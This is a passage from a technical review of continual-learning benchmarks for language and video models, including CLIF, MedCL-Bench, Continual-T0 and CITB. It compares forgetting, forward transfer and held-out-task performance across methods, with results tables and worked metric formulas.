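| Multi-task training | 74.34 | 3.95 | 77.72 |

A-GEM is a variant of gradient episodic memory. In 2019, MbPA++ beat simple replay by 12.8 points on the five text datasets, but here it led by only 0.2. Neither method was significantly better than replay on any metric.

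Scores varied by several points from run to run, so the experiment could only detect large differences. Even replay's eight-point advantage in final accuracy over ordinary sequential training was not statistically significant. The three methods may not be equally good, but the results give no reason to prefer the more elaborate ones on this stream.

Forgetting also depended heavily on the stream. It was negligible when the model tagged parts of speech in one language after another, or judged whether one sentence followed from another in successive types of text. Results from one stream would therefore be a poor basis for predicting results on the others.

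Although Hussain and colleagues require a general learner to handle unseen tasks, their streams contain no held-out tasks. The area under the test curve includes scores on tasks the model has not yet reached, but combines them with scores on tasks it has already learned.

Their benchmark has not become the single standard. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) still uses the four-dataset and 15-task sequences, along with TRACE, a newer collection that includes code and mathematics.

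### A growing pool instead of a fixed list

Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues (2024), in *ONEBench to Test Them All*, tried to avoid a fixed list of tasks. They pooled individual questions from existing benchmarks and let others add questions and results. A user can enter a subject such as immunology, and the system finds relevant questions and ranks models on them.

To combine different measures, they convert the results on each question into a ranking of the models that attempted it. They then use the Plackett–Luce model, which gives each competitor a positive strength, γ. For three models, the probability of the order A, B, C is:

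P(A, B, C) = γ(A) / [γ(A) + γ(B) + γ(C)] × γ(B) / [γ(B) + γ(C)]

If the strengths are 3, 2 and 1, this is 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. The procedure finds the strengths that make the observed rankings most probable. It doesn't require adding a BLEU score to an accuracy or testing every model on the same questions.

Ghosh and colleagues compared their rankings with those from average scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two orders are identical. τ was 0.99 for one collection of language tests and 0.64 for a more varied collection that included images. The lower value does not show which ranking is better, since the researchers regard averaging as flawed. Their rankings remained accurate by this measure when they removed 95% of the data.

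The best models varied considerably by subject. Rankings based on 1,000 questions about a particular concept had an average rank correlation (τ) of 0.83 with the overall ranking, compared with 0.93 for rankings based on 1,000 random questions. This supports the objection to a single ranking, but also shows that a shared pool of questions can produce several rankings.

A drawback of converting scores to ranks is that a narrow win counts the same as a large one. A changing pool also makes results harder to reproduce unless researchers record exactly which questions they used. ONEBench tests finished models, so it doesn't measure forgetting or how well a model learns from a sequence. A growing pool could be a useful source of new held-out tasks, but researchers would need to add a training sequence and keep those tasks out of it.

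### A dedicated benchmark for medicine

Some researchers still see a need for more dedicated benchmarks. Chen and colleagues, for example, note that no benchmark tests continual alignment, the repeated adjustment of a model to human values, in scenarios where norms conflict.

Zeng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MedCL-Bench*, give practical reasons for a medical continual learning benchmark. Privacy rules often prevent hospitals from pooling patient records, so a model may have to train at one hospital and then move to the next. Diagnostic standards and treatment guidelines change. An update may also improve a model on new data while causing unnoticed damage to an ability that clinicians rely on.

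Zeng and colleagues arranged ten public biomedical datasets in eight orders. The tasks include answering questions, checking scientific claims, and identifying interactions between drugs. Because the original datasets use different measures, they turned every task into classification and scored it by accuracy. This makes the average easier to interpret than the decaScore, but it treats every error as equally serious. They acknowledge the need for measures that reflect clinical harm.

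The benchmark only partly reproduces the situation that motivates it. Its sequences consist of public research datasets rather than data from different hospitals. Several of the methods also store old examples, which a hospital might not be allowed to pass on.

These are averages over the eight orders for T5, with the lowest and highest accuracy in brackets. The baseline for forward transfer is the original pretrained model:

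| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Forward transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sequential training | 28.5 (19.4–36.2) | −25.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 48.1 (41.3–56.2) | −25.7 |
| Replay, five examples per task | 60.3 (58.1–63.6) | −25.6 |
| Gradient episodic memory | 70.9 (66.8–73.7) | −25.2 |
| Adapters | 72.5 (72.0–73.3) | −25.9 |
| Multi-task training | 76.1 (75.2–77.0) | not applicable |

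Adapters, which leave the original weights fixed, gave the best accuracy among these continual-learning methods, and their accuracy varied least between task orders. Replay methods took roughly four to nine times as much computing time as ordinary sequential training, which accuracy alone does not measure.

The ranking of methods changed with the language model. In a smaller experiment with one task order and less training, gradient episodic memory fell from 68.8% on T5 to 38.2% on Qwen-0.6B, a small model of a different design. Ordinary sequential training rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, overtaking it. A dedicated benchmark can therefore show that a method's performance depends heavily on the model, even if it doesn't cover every field.

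Forward transfer was almost the same for every method, even though average accuracy ranged from 28.5% to 72.5%. The methods that best preserved performance on old tasks therefore did not prepare the model any better for the next one. After training on earlier tasks, the models were about 25 points worse at the next task than the original T5 had been, possibly because they kept answering in the format of the task they had just learned.

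## Few-shot tests on held-out tasks

In *Learn Continually, Generalize Rapidly*, Jin, Lin and colleagues (2021) tested whether language models that remember old tasks are also better prepared for new ones. They trained models on a sequence of tasks, then gave them a few examples of tasks from outside it. On one of their two benchmarks, replay greatly reduced forgetting but did not help with the new tasks. A pretrained model that had not been trained on the sequence did about as well on the new tasks as the best model that had, and better than most.

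### A sequence followed by 16 examples

Jin and colleagues call their set-up CLIF, for continual learning of few-shot learners. A model trains on the tasks one at a time, without returning to earlier ones. The researchers then take the finished model, train it separately on each held-out task with 16 examples per class, and test it on that task. There are two versions:

- CLIF-26 has nine training tasks from GLUE, with at most 10,000 examples each. Its 17 held-out tasks include sentiment, sentence inference and entity typing (deciding what kind of thing a name refers to).
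- CLIF-55 has 45 training tasks, with only 90 examples per class, and 10 held-out tasks.

The main model is BART, a pretrained language model that generates its answer as text. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the label exactly.

Instant accuracy is the average score on the training tasks, each measured immediately after the model learns it. Final accuracy is the usual average accuracy at the end of the sequence. Few-shot accuracy is the average over the held-out tasks, after training on the 16 examples per class. To find out whether the sequence helped, the researchers also give the same few examples to a model that never trained on it:

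Relative gain = (few-shot accuracy after the sequence − few-shot accuracy without it) / few-shot accuracy without it

BART scored 58.96% after ordinary sequential training on CLIF-26 and 60.99% without it. The relative gain is (58.96 − 60.99) / 60.99 = −3.3%, so sequential training made BART slightly worse at learning new tasks.

Many of the held-out tasks resemble the training tasks. By the researchers' categories, nine of the ten in CLIF-55 are of a type that also appears in the training sequence. For example, the model trains on detecting hate speech about gender and disability, and the held-out tasks include hate speech about race and religion. Such tests measure generalisation to a new dataset more than to a new kind of task. The researchers also used three of CLIF-26's held-out tasks to decide how long the few-shot training should last, so those three were not completely held out.

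*Defining Benchmarks for Continual Few-Shot Learning*, by Antoniou, Patacchiola and colleagues (2020), measures how well a model retains what it learned from little data. The model receives a series of small image datasets and is then tested on new pictures of the classes in that series. CLIF, despite its similar name, measures whether a long sequence of tasks prepares a model for tasks outside that sequence.

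### Less forgetting without better learning

These are the main results, in per cent. The ± figures are the spread that Jin and colleagues report over three runs:

| Method | CLIF-26 final | CLIF-26 few-shot | CLIF-55 final | CLIF-55 few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, no sequence | – | 61.0 ± 0.5 | – | 68.5 ± 0.7 |
| BART, ordinary sequential training | 19.7 | 59.0 ± 3.2 | 49.5 | 66.1 ± 0.6 |
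| BART, MbPA++ (replay) | 59.5 | 56.3 ± 1.4 | 51.8 | 61.0 ± 3.5 |
| BART, multi-task training | 74.1 | 55.0 ± 2.5 | 63.8 | 70.2 ± 0.4 |
| BiHNet, ordinary sequential training | 53.2 | 58.8 ± 1.6 | 44.0 | 66.2 ± 0.6 |
| BiHNet, elastic weight consolidation | 56.2 | 58.4 ± 1.7 | 7.2 | 58.1 ± 0.8 |
| BiHNet-Reg | 77.2 | 60.1 ± 1.1 | 56.2 | 68.5 ± 0.2 |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 55.2 | 47.0 | 52.7 | 59.5 |

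On CLIF-26, MbPA++ raised final accuracy by 40 points, but few-shot accuracy fell from 59.0% to 56.3%. That drop is smaller than the spread between runs of ordinary sequential training, so it may be noise. On CLIF-55, final accuracy rose by only 2.3 points and few-shot accuracy fell by 5.1. Three runs are too few to be sure that replay hurt few-shot accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

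The 40-point rise is also weak evidence that replay restored BART's skills. Always guessing the most common label would score 55.2% on the CLIF-26 training tasks, so BART could hardly have scored as low as 19.7% if it had been choosing among the right labels. It was probably often writing labels from other tasks. Replay corrected this but left BART only 4.3 points above the guessing baseline, so it may have restored the answer formats more than the skills. On CLIF-55, final accuracy with replay was slightly below the corresponding baseline.

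Even so, the model that had apparently forgotten nearly everything learned the held-out tasks at least as well as the model that replayed old examples. A model can lose the ability to perform its old tasks while keeping much of what helps it learn new ones.

Multi-task training gave BART much better accuracy on the training tasks in both benchmarks. But among the methods in the table that beat guessing, it had the lowest few-shot accuracy on CLIF-26 and the highest on CLIF-55. Jin and colleagues suggest that on CLIF-26 it overwrote useful knowledge from BART's pretraining, which final accuracy would not reveal.

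### A method that improved both scores

BiHNet-Reg, the researchers' own method, does better on old and new tasks than ordinary sequential training. It leaves BART's weights fixed and inserts adapters between its layers. A second network, called a hypernetwork, generates the adapters' weights from a numerical summary of the task's examples.

During the sequence, the hypernetwork practises with two summaries of each task, one computed from all its examples and one from a small sample. The small sample imitates the conditions of the few-shot test. To limit forgetting, the researchers save the adapter weights that the hypernetwork generates for each old task before a new one begins. They then add a penalty to the new task's loss:

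Penalty = λ × ‖θ(j) − θ_old(j)‖²

Here θ(j) is the set of adapter weights that the hypernetwork now generates for old task j, θ_old(j) is the saved set, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The method stores summaries of old tasks but none of their examples.

The fairest comparison is with the same hypernetwork trained without the penalty. Adding the penalty raised few-shot accuracy from 58.8% to 60.1% on CLIF-26, a gain within the spread between runs, and from 66.2% to 68.5% on CLIF-55, a gain well outside it. Elastic weight consolidation instead lowered few-shot accuracy on CLIF-55 to 58.1% and left the hypernetwork with a final accuracy of 7.2%.

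These results suggest that forgetting can harm the learning of new tasks, but that reducing it is not enough, because the way a method protects old tasks also affects how well the model learns new ones.

### What the skipped sequence reveals

BART scored 61.0% and 68.5% on the held-out tasks without training on the task sequence first. It matched or beat every continual learner in the table, and only multi-task training on CLIF-55 clearly exceeded it.

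Jin and colleagues report relative gains of 1.8% and 4.2% for BiHNet-Reg over a weak baseline, a BART model with frozen weights and new adapters. Against ordinary BART, which is stronger, the figures are −1.5% and zero. They acknowledge that BiHNet-Reg does not rival ordinary BART and attribute this to the limited capacity of adapters. One variant reached 61.6% on CLIF-26, slightly above ordinary BART, but scored only 66.5% on CLIF-55.

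The hypernetwork also starts with random weights. Without training on the sequence, it must learn to produce useful adapters from just 16 examples per class, and it scores just 52.7% on CLIF-26. Some of its improvement during the sequence therefore comes from learning to produce useful adapters in the first place. BERT had a similar advantage in the online codelength experiment, where earlier training prepared its final layer.

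CLIF can therefore show that one method does less damage than another, but it provides little evidence that any of them accumulated knowledge that ordinary BART lacked. Comparing only continual learners would not reveal this. Similar baselines have beaten continual learning methods on image benchmarks, although those benchmarks tested the training tasks themselves. *A Simple Baseline that Questions the Use of Pretrained-Models in Continual Learning* (2022) uses a frozen pretrained network and represents each class by the average of its features. *Random Representations Outperform Online Continually Learned Representations* (2024) replaces the learned features with fixed random ones, which beat leading methods on recent tests where data arrives in a stream.

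Guessing the commonest label already scores 47.0% on CLIF-26's held-out tasks and 59.5% on CLIF-55's. This makes the relative gains look smaller than they are. Srinivasan, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *CLiMB*, address the problem in a benchmark for models that handle images and text, by subtracting the score expected from chance:

Corrected gain = (score after the sequence − score without it) / (score without it − chance score)

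On CLIF-55, BART scored 68.5 without training on the task sequence, 9 points above the 59.5 from always guessing the most common label. After training on the sequence with replay, it scored 61.0, losing most of that margin. If the score for guessing replaces chance in the calculation, replay's result becomes (61.0 − 68.5) / (68.5 − 59.5), or about −83%, instead of the reported −10.9%.

This baseline is a little too strict, because it relies on knowing the most common test label, which a model can't infer from a training set with 16 examples of every class. A model that only matches the baseline may still have learned something. But a spread of 3.5 points between runs is a serious problem when the useful range is about 9 points.

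### Can earlier training beat the baseline?

*CrossFit*, by Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), suggests that training on earlier tasks can help a model learn new ones from a few examples, at least when the earlier tasks are learned together. They trained BART on many tasks at once and then gave it a few examples of held-out ones. Training on 45 classification tasks improved performance on 10 others by an average of 11.7%, compared with no earlier training. Training on 45 non-classification tasks worked just as well, with a gain of 11.9%. When they randomly assigned 120 tasks to training and 20 to the final test, the gain was 35.1%.

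*CrossFit* calculates the gain for each task and then averages the gains, whereas CLIF averages the accuracies first. Suppose earlier training raises one score from 50 to 70 and lowers another from 40 to 30. The gains are 40% and −25%, which average 7.5%. Under CLIF's formula, the mean score rises from 45 to 50, a gain of 11.1%. The two benchmarks' percentages are therefore not directly comparable, and low starting scores can have a large effect on the *CrossFit* figures.

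CLIF's multi-task training had a relative gain of only 2.5% on CLIF-55 and a relative loss of 9.7% on CLIF-26, so training in sequence does not seem to be the only reason the benefit was missing in CLIF. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the difference.

Srinivasan and colleagues found little benefit from training a model on a sequence of four tasks that combined images and text. Replay preserved performance on the old tasks better than the other methods that retrained the whole network, but every method they tested on later tasks with reduced data did worse there than the original model. Two of these later tasks still supplied 2,048 examples per class, which is a lot for a "low-shot" test. In one text-only case the sequence did help, as training on three of the four tasks made a version of the model with stronger language ability better at learning to classify the sentiment of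 film reviews from 16 or 32 examples per class.

### Evidence that forgetting less helps

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, reached a more favourable conclusion about preventing forgetting. They argued that earlier studies found a conflict between remembering and learning because of how those studies measured learning. The studies trained a model on a new task under restrictions that protect old tasks but slow new learning, then tested it on that task.

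One study trained a network on a sequence of image-classification tasks. After each task, the researchers froze a copy of the network and trained a temporary linear classifier on its internal representations, using a few examples per class from the next task. They recorded the classifier's accuracy, discarded it, and continued the sequence. In most of their experiments, less forgetting correlated with higher accuracy on the next task, with rank correlations above 0.5. The correlations were between 0.86 and 0.92 for 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, but as low as 0.16 when the same images were divided into tasks differently.

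The correlation does not show that remembering caused the better learning. Two of the methods that forgot least could use all the old data while training on each new task, and training on more data could itself have produced better representations. The next task also usually came from the same image collection.

One exception may help explain the CLIF results. A method applied to networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, trained each task's new classifier before adjusting the rest of the network. On tasks made from CIFAR-10, another set of small photographs, networks trained this way forgot more than those trained with the best method (3.4 points against 1.4), but they learned the next task better and retained more of their ImageNet accuracy. For a pretrained model, forgetting what it learned in pretraining may matter more than forgetting earlier tasks in the sequence.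 This fits the suggestion that multi-task training damaged BART on CLIF-26.

### Relearning old tasks and learning new ones

A few-shot test can also measure memory if the model has trained on the task before. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers on sequences of 5 to 20 tasks. After each task, they tested the classifier on every past and future task, first with no examples and then after brief training on 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples.

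A network trained with no protection against forgetting was often close to chance on its old tasks when given no examples. Five examples brought it close to the accuracy of methods that had replayed old data throughout training, but helped much less on tasks the network had not yet learned. Inamdar and colleagues conclude that the examples brought back earlier learning that had become hard to access.

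MbPA++ already uses this effect by briefly retraining on similar stored examples before it answers each question. Quick recovery on an old task therefore helps someone who wants the model to do that task again, but it is weak evidence that the model will learn an unfamiliar task quickly.

Future tasks test new learning better than a common measure of plasticity, accuracy on each task just after full training, which was almost the same for every method. After 10 examples of future tasks, the methods differed considerably. Elastic weight consolidation did well on a short sequence of digit tasks but got steadily worse at learning new tasks on longer sequences. Sequential training with no protection against forgetting remained competitive with the specialised methods. As in most image benchmarks, the future tasks were generally other classes from the same image datasets or rotated versions of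 the same pictures.

### Per-shot plasticity

Inamdar and colleagues also propose a measure of how quickly a model adapts, called per-shot plasticity. Let e(k) be the model's error after k examples, and K the largest number of examples. They draw the error curve from k = 0 to K and find the area under it by joining the measured points with straight lines. They then rescale it so that the worst error on the curve counts as 1 and the best as 0:

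Per-shot plasticity = (area / K − lowest error) / (highest error − lowest error)

A lower value means faster adaptation. The printed equation subtracts the lowest error before dividing by K, which would allow values above 1, but the paper describes the measure as running from 0 to 1.

Consider three invented models, tested after zero, one and two examples:

| Model | Error after 0 | Error after 1 | Error after 2 | Per-shot plasticity |
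|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

For model A, the area is (0.80 + 0.30) / 2 + (0.30 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.80, so the result is (0.80 / 2 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.33. The measure reflects that A improves sooner than B, although both start and finish with the same error.

Model C has the best per-shot plasticity, although it still gets 70% of its answers wrong. It improved very little, and almost all of that improvement came from the first example. The rescaling removes the starting score, the final score and the size of the improvement. Learning curve area, which averages accuracy over the early stages of training, would rank C last. Per-shot plasticity is therefore useful only alongside accuracy.

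By this measure, sequential training with no protection against forgetting adapted fastest. Replay methods reached high few-shot accuracy but adapted more slowly. For most methods, the rate of adaptation barely changed over the task sequence, so there was little evidence that they were learning how to learn.

The training settings make some of these comparisons hard to interpret. The models took only 10 training steps on the new examples, and the size of the steps differed between methods. On one 20-task sequence, unprotected training and elastic weight consolidation adapted fastest to future tasks, but their steps were at least twice as large as those of the other methods, which may explain part of their advantage.

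Inamdar and colleagues then tried to improve adaptation by letting models practise on a few examples from upcoming tasks, usually the next three. They left those tasks out of the forward test. The practice improved few-shot accuracy on later tasks for most methods, except in a sequence whose tasks had little in common, where it appeared to reduce accuracy. Yet per-shot plasticity improved in that sequence, so the weakness that model C illustrates also appeared in a real experiment.

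### Video models tested outside their sequence

*CL-VISTA*, by Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), tests pretrained video question-answering models on a sequence of eight tasks, beginning with counting and ending with reasoning about events. After the last task, the researchers test the model on five outside benchmarks without giving it any examples, much as others test instruction-tuned language models on held-out tasks.

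These are results for a model called Video-LLaVA:

| Method | Final accuracy on the sequence (%) | Backward transfer | Average on outside benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no sequence | 40.3 | – | 32.7 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 68.6 | −11.1 | 43.9 |
| Replay | 71.0 | −8.2 | 44.7 |
| MR-LoRA | 79.0 | 0.0 | 39.0 |
| DISCO | 77.4 | −0.9 | 37.9 |
| RegLoRA | 54.0 | −25.4 | 38.7 |
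| Multi-task training | 77.9 | – | 42.6 |

MR-LoRA and DISCO keep separate weights for each task and choose among them when a question arrives. They almost eliminated forgetting but scored 4.9 and 6.0 points below ordinary sequential training on the outside benchmarks. Guo and colleagues suggest that choosing among task-specific weights makes it harder to transfer knowledge to unfamiliar videos.

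The paper describes a general trade-off between preventing forgetting and generalising, but its results are more mixed. Replay improved both scores. RegLoRA, a penalty method, led to more forgetting and worse generalisation than ordinary sequential training. The trade-off is clearest for the two methods that isolate tasks most completely.

A single benchmark, NExT-QA, accounts for about two-thirds of MR-LoRA's deficit and slightly more of DISCO's. Its questions are about causes and the order of events, so it resembles the last task in the sequence. Ordinary sequential training may have benefited from finishing on that task. The researchers used only one task order, so they could not test this.

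Unlike BART in CLIF, Video-LLaVA gained a good deal from training on the sequence. Even ordinary sequential training raised its average on the outside benchmarks by 11.2 points. The same training raised the average of a second model, VideoLLaMA2, by less, from 41.2 to 44.5, while replay raised it to 48.8. MR-LoRA again prevented almost all forgetting of the sequence, but VideoLLaMA2's average on the outside benchmarks fell slightly, to 40.0.

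## Instruction-tuned models tested on tasks kept out of training

The models in CLIF were trained on 16 examples per class before each held-out test, so their scores reflected both what they had kept from the sequence and what they learned from those examples. By contrast, a model trained to follow written instructions can attempt a new task from its description, without further training or a new output layer.

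Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, rewrote 62 text datasets as instructions, with ten templates for each, and used them to train FLAN, a language model with 137 billion weights. FLAN writes its answers as text, and for classification tasks the instruction lists the permitted answers. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, all from types of task left out of its instruction tuning. Scores on held-out tasks were much lower when the training inputs had no instructions, or only the name of the task and dataset. Instruction tuning also lowered these scores in models with 8 billion weights or fewer.

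FLAN learned all its training tasks together. Continual-T0 and CITB test how well an instruction-tuned model performs unseen tasks as it goes on to learn more tasks one at a time.

### Continual-T0: eight new tasks and 12 held-out datasets

*Fine-tuned Language Models are Continual Learners* (Scialom, Chakrabarty and Muresan, 2022) starts from T0, a version of T5 trained on 50 datasets at once, all phrased as instructions. The held-out test uses 12 other datasets covering four types of task: sentence inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, identifying the sense of a word, and completing a passage.

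T0 learned eight new text-generation tasks in sequence: simplifying sentences, writing headlines containing a given word, composing haiku, answering questions about COVID-19 from memory, writing questions that a passage answers, replying with empathy, explaining how two sentences are related, and imitating the tweets of well-known people. Training on each task included replaying 1% of the data from earlier ones, which came to 1,000 examples for each of T0's original datasets. No data from the 12 held-out datasets was replayed.

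Before running the full sequence, they tried three of the new tasks separately. The model learned each one equally well whether they replayed nothing, 0.25% or 1%. Its held-out score collapsed without replay, was almost stable with 0.25%, and did not change with 1%. They report no run of all eight tasks without replay, so the collapse is established only for single new tasks.

These are the results for the full sequence. The comparison method, LAMOL, replays examples that the model generates itself:

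| Model and method | T0's original tasks, before | After | Held-out datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights, 1% replay | 49.8 | 47.9 | 48.2 | 46.6 |
| The same, tasks in reverse order | 49.8 | 48.1 | 48.2 | 48.8 |
| 3 billion weights, LAMOL | 49.8 | 32.6 | 48.2 | 33.6 |
| 11 billion weights, 1% replay | 54.2 | 53.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

The small losses on the held-out datasets depend partly on where the sequence stops. During the sequence, the smaller model's score ranged from 46.6 to 48.9 and the larger model's from 64.4 to 66.7. Both happened to finish at their lowest point. When the task order was reversed, the final score was slightly above the starting score.

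The 11-billion-parameter model also provides a weaker test because it is T0pp, a version whose original training included several of the 12 datasets. This overlap may explain part of its 17-point lead over the smaller model.

Scialom and colleagues count a held-out answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly. T0's developers instead took the permitted answer to which the model gave the highest probability. The stricter rule reflects what a user would see, but a model that has started answering in the wrong form fails it just as one that has lost the skill does. Some of LAMOL's 15-point drop could come from answers in the wrong form.

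### Keeping a score level and raising it

A held-out score that stays level while a model learns eight more tasks shows that the model kept an ability it already had, not that the new tasks made it better at anything else. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) draws the same distinction for fine-tuning research, where many comparisons measure damage to existing abilities rather than whether the model generalises in new ways.

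The step-by-step results for Continual-T0 show no sign of such a gain within the sequence either, with forward transfer close to zero. Just before training on each of the seven later tasks, the smaller model scored on average 0.9 points below the original T0 on that task, and the larger model scored 0.6 points above it, using one text-quality measure per task.

Related training also did not visibly help with the held-out datasets. In the explanation task, the model receives two sentences and the relationship between them, and must explain why that relationship holds. This is close to sentence inference, one of the held-out task types, yet after training on the explanation task, the smaller model's held-out score fell from 48.6 to 47.4 and the larger model's from 66.4 to 65.0.

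### Combined instructions

Scialom and colleagues came closer to testing new ability when they combined instructions that the model had learned separately. During training, each headline instruction named one word to include. In the test, some named two or three. The model included every requested word 77% of the time with one word, 50% with two and 40% with three. If it had an independent 77% chance of including each word, the last two figures would be 59% and 46%, only slightly higher than the actual results.

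They also asked the model to write tweets about a topic in a particular person's style and to include a given word. The model included the word 46.4% of the time, compared with 10.7% when the instruction did not ask for it. Naming an emotion in a haiku instruction affected the tone of the poem, even though emotions had appeared only in the dialogue task.

This is good evidence that the model can follow a new combination of familiar parts. None of the comparisons includes a model trained on the same eight tasks together, so it is unclear whether learning them in sequence makes such combinations easier or harder to follow.

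### Why Continual-T0 forgot so little

To find the cause, Scialom and colleagues repeated the sequence with models that had no instruction tuning. T5 with 3 billion weights did about as well as T0 on the eight new tasks. The much smaller T5-small scored lower but kept most of what it learned. A randomly initialised network with 3 billion weights failed to learn the tasks properly. They concluded that the ability to learn continually comes from pretraining, not from scale or instruction tuning.

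The T5-small result is reasonable evidence against scale as the explanation. The random network is weaker evidence about forgetting because it had learned so little. Its haiku score was 9.6 both after training on haiku alone and at the end of the sequence. None of these control models has a held-out score, so the explanation covers only the eight trained tasks, not the stability of the held-out score.

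### CITB: three test sets after every task

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *CITB*, compared a wider range of methods. They used SuperNI, a collection of more than 1,600 language tasks, each with a written definition and examples. They first trained T5-small on 100 of these tasks together to teach it to follow instructions. They then trained it on a sequence of either 19 dialogue tasks or 38 mixed tasks, made up of the same 19 and 19 others such as sentence ordering and detecting toxic language. After each task in the sequence, they tested the model on three sets:

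- the tasks it had learned so far in the sequence, plus the next one
- the 100 initial tasks
- 119 held-out tasks from 12 categories, which neither stage of training included.

The score throughout is ROUGE-L, a version of the wording measure in decaNLP, from 0 to 100. These are averages over three runs:

| Method | 19 tasks: average | 19 tasks: forward transfer | 19 tasks: initial tasks | 19 tasks: held-out | 38 tasks: average | 38 tasks: held-out |
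|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned model, before the sequence | 22.5 | – | 43.5 | 36.5 | 30.5 | 36.5 |
| Ordinary sequential training | 35.7 | 18.5 | 38.6 | 32.3 | 34.8 | 35.9 |
| Equal penalty on every weight | 35.6 | 17.5 | 39.4 | 34.9 | 36.1 | 34.9 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 34.5 | 16.8 | 37.0 | 32.5 | 38.6 | 34.0 |
| A-GEM, 10 stored examples per task | 33.2 | 19.1 | 38.6 | 32.4 | 39.3 | 34.1 |
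| Replay, 10 stored examples per task | 38.4 | 23.7 | 42.7 | 32.4 | 43.1 | 30.1 |
| Replay, 50 stored examples per task | 40.4 | 22.9 | 47.1 | 31.8 | not tested | not tested |
| Multi-task training | 42.1 | – | 44.7 | 32.8 | 44.9 | 33.9 |
| Sequential training from ordinary T5 | 29.6 | 8.0 | 17.3 | 16.5 | 31.3 | 31.2 |

The instruction-tuned model scored 36.5 on the held-out tasks before the training sequence began, and every method finished below that score. Multi-task training also finished below it, so learning the tasks one at a time cannot be the only cause of the drop.

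Replay was the best continual-learning method on the trained tasks in both sequences. On the 38-task sequence, however, it was the worst on the held-out tasks, scoring almost six points below ordinary sequential training. This difference is unlikely to be noise, since each method's scores varied by about half a point between runs. On the dialogue sequence, the scores for replay and ordinary training were too close to separate.

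Ordinary sequential training did better than Zhang and colleagues expected. On the dialogue tasks it matched both penalty methods and A-GEM. On the longer sequence those methods had higher average scores on the trained tasks, though they did not forget less. Ordinary training had the highest score on held-out tasks, two points above multi-task training. Hu and colleagues saw a similar small advantage over multi-task training in their robot experiments. They have no firm explanation, but suggest that a constantly changing objective may keep a model from fitting its training tasks too closely.

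The last row of the table is the best sign that training on a sequence of tasks can improve a model on tasks outside it. T5 with no initial instruction tuning scored 16.5 on the held-out tasks after the dialogue sequence and 31.2 after the mixed one, although the mixed sequence had only 100 training examples per task and the dialogue sequence had 500. This fits Wei and colleagues' finding that held-out scores rose as they added more types of task to instruction tuning.

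### A forward transfer score without a baseline

CITB calculates forward transfer as the average score on each task just before the model trains on it:

FWT = the mean, over i = 2 to T, of a(i−1,i)

The forward transfer formula subtracts no baseline, so the score includes whatever the model could already do before the sequence began. Ordinary sequential training has a forward transfer of 18.5 on the dialogue sequence, but the instruction-tuned model averaged 22.5 on the same tasks before training on any of them. Subtracting 22.5 gives about −4, meaning that earlier dialogue tasks left the model worse at the next one. For replay with 10 examples, the corrected figure is about +1. Both corrected figures are approximate because the 22.5 average includes the first task and forward transfer does not.

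The missing baseline also affects comparisons between the sequences. Zhang and colleagues report a particularly large improvement in forward transfer on the longer sequence, where ordinary sequential training scores 29.8, compared with 18.5 on the shorter one. The starting model's average is also higher on the longer sequence, at 30.5 compared with 22.5, so about 8 of those 11 points come from tasks that were already easier for that model. *Continual Learning in Vision-Language Models via Aligned Model Merging* (2025) avoids the problem by subtracting the original model's zero-shot score.

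### How far CITB's results extend

CITB's standard instruction contains a definition and two worked examples. Zhang and colleagues call the held-out scores zero-shot because the model never trains on those tasks, but it does see the two examples in each prompt. After ordinary training on the 38-task sequence, the held-out score was 35.9 with the full instruction, 23.6 without the examples and 2.8 with only a task identifier. The full instruction also reduced forgetting. Backward transfer was −2.8 with it and −30.3 with only the identifier.

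Sequential training without replay did much less damage in CITB than in Continual-T0. This may be because CITB's prompts indicate what kind of answer each task needs, and because the model trains on at most 500 examples of a new task, compared with 100,000 in Continual-T0.

Replay protected the held-out score in Continual-T0 but lowered it in CITB, possibly because CITB stored fewer examples. Continual-T0 kept 1,000 examples from each of 50 datasets, while CITB kept 10 or 50 from each of its initial tasks and trained on them repeatedly. With 50 examples per task, replay scored higher on the initial tasks than multi-task training did, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to that repetition. A model that overfits a small set of stored examples could well become worse at other tasks, but neither study tested this.

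T5-small is also a small model, even by the standards of 2023. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that larger versions of T5 generalise to new tasks considerably better, so the methods might rank differently on those models.

### What makes a task unseen

A researcher can hold out a dataset, a whole category of task or a skill, and these tests differ in difficulty. Holding out only a dataset is the weakest test because the model has already been trained on the same task, as when a model trained on Yelp reviews is tested on Amazon reviews.

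Wei and colleagues group their datasets into 12 clusters and count a dataset as unseen only if the model has trained on nothing from the same cluster. They also exclude clusters too similar to the one being tested, such as paraphrase tasks when they test sentence inference. *InstructDial* (2022) applies the same idea to dialogue. Its six held-out tasks include working out how two speakers are related, so the training set excludes every task about relationships.

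*SAPT* (2024) shows how much easier the test becomes when the categories overlap. SAPT trains a small module for each task and learns how to combine the modules for each input. Its training sequence covers five categories of SuperNI task, and its "unseen" test uses three more tasks from each of the same five. These are ROUGE-L scores:

| Category | Original T5 | After the sequence, O-LoRA | After the sequence, SAPT |
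|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 7.5 | 4.4 | 11.6 |
| Information extraction | 6.7 | 9.9 | 29.7 |
| Question answering | 4.3 | 25.4 | 38.0 |
| Summarisation | 12.1 | 8.3 | 13.8 |
| Sentiment | 4.5 | 50.4 | 50.6 |
| Average | 7.0 | 19.7 | 28.7 |

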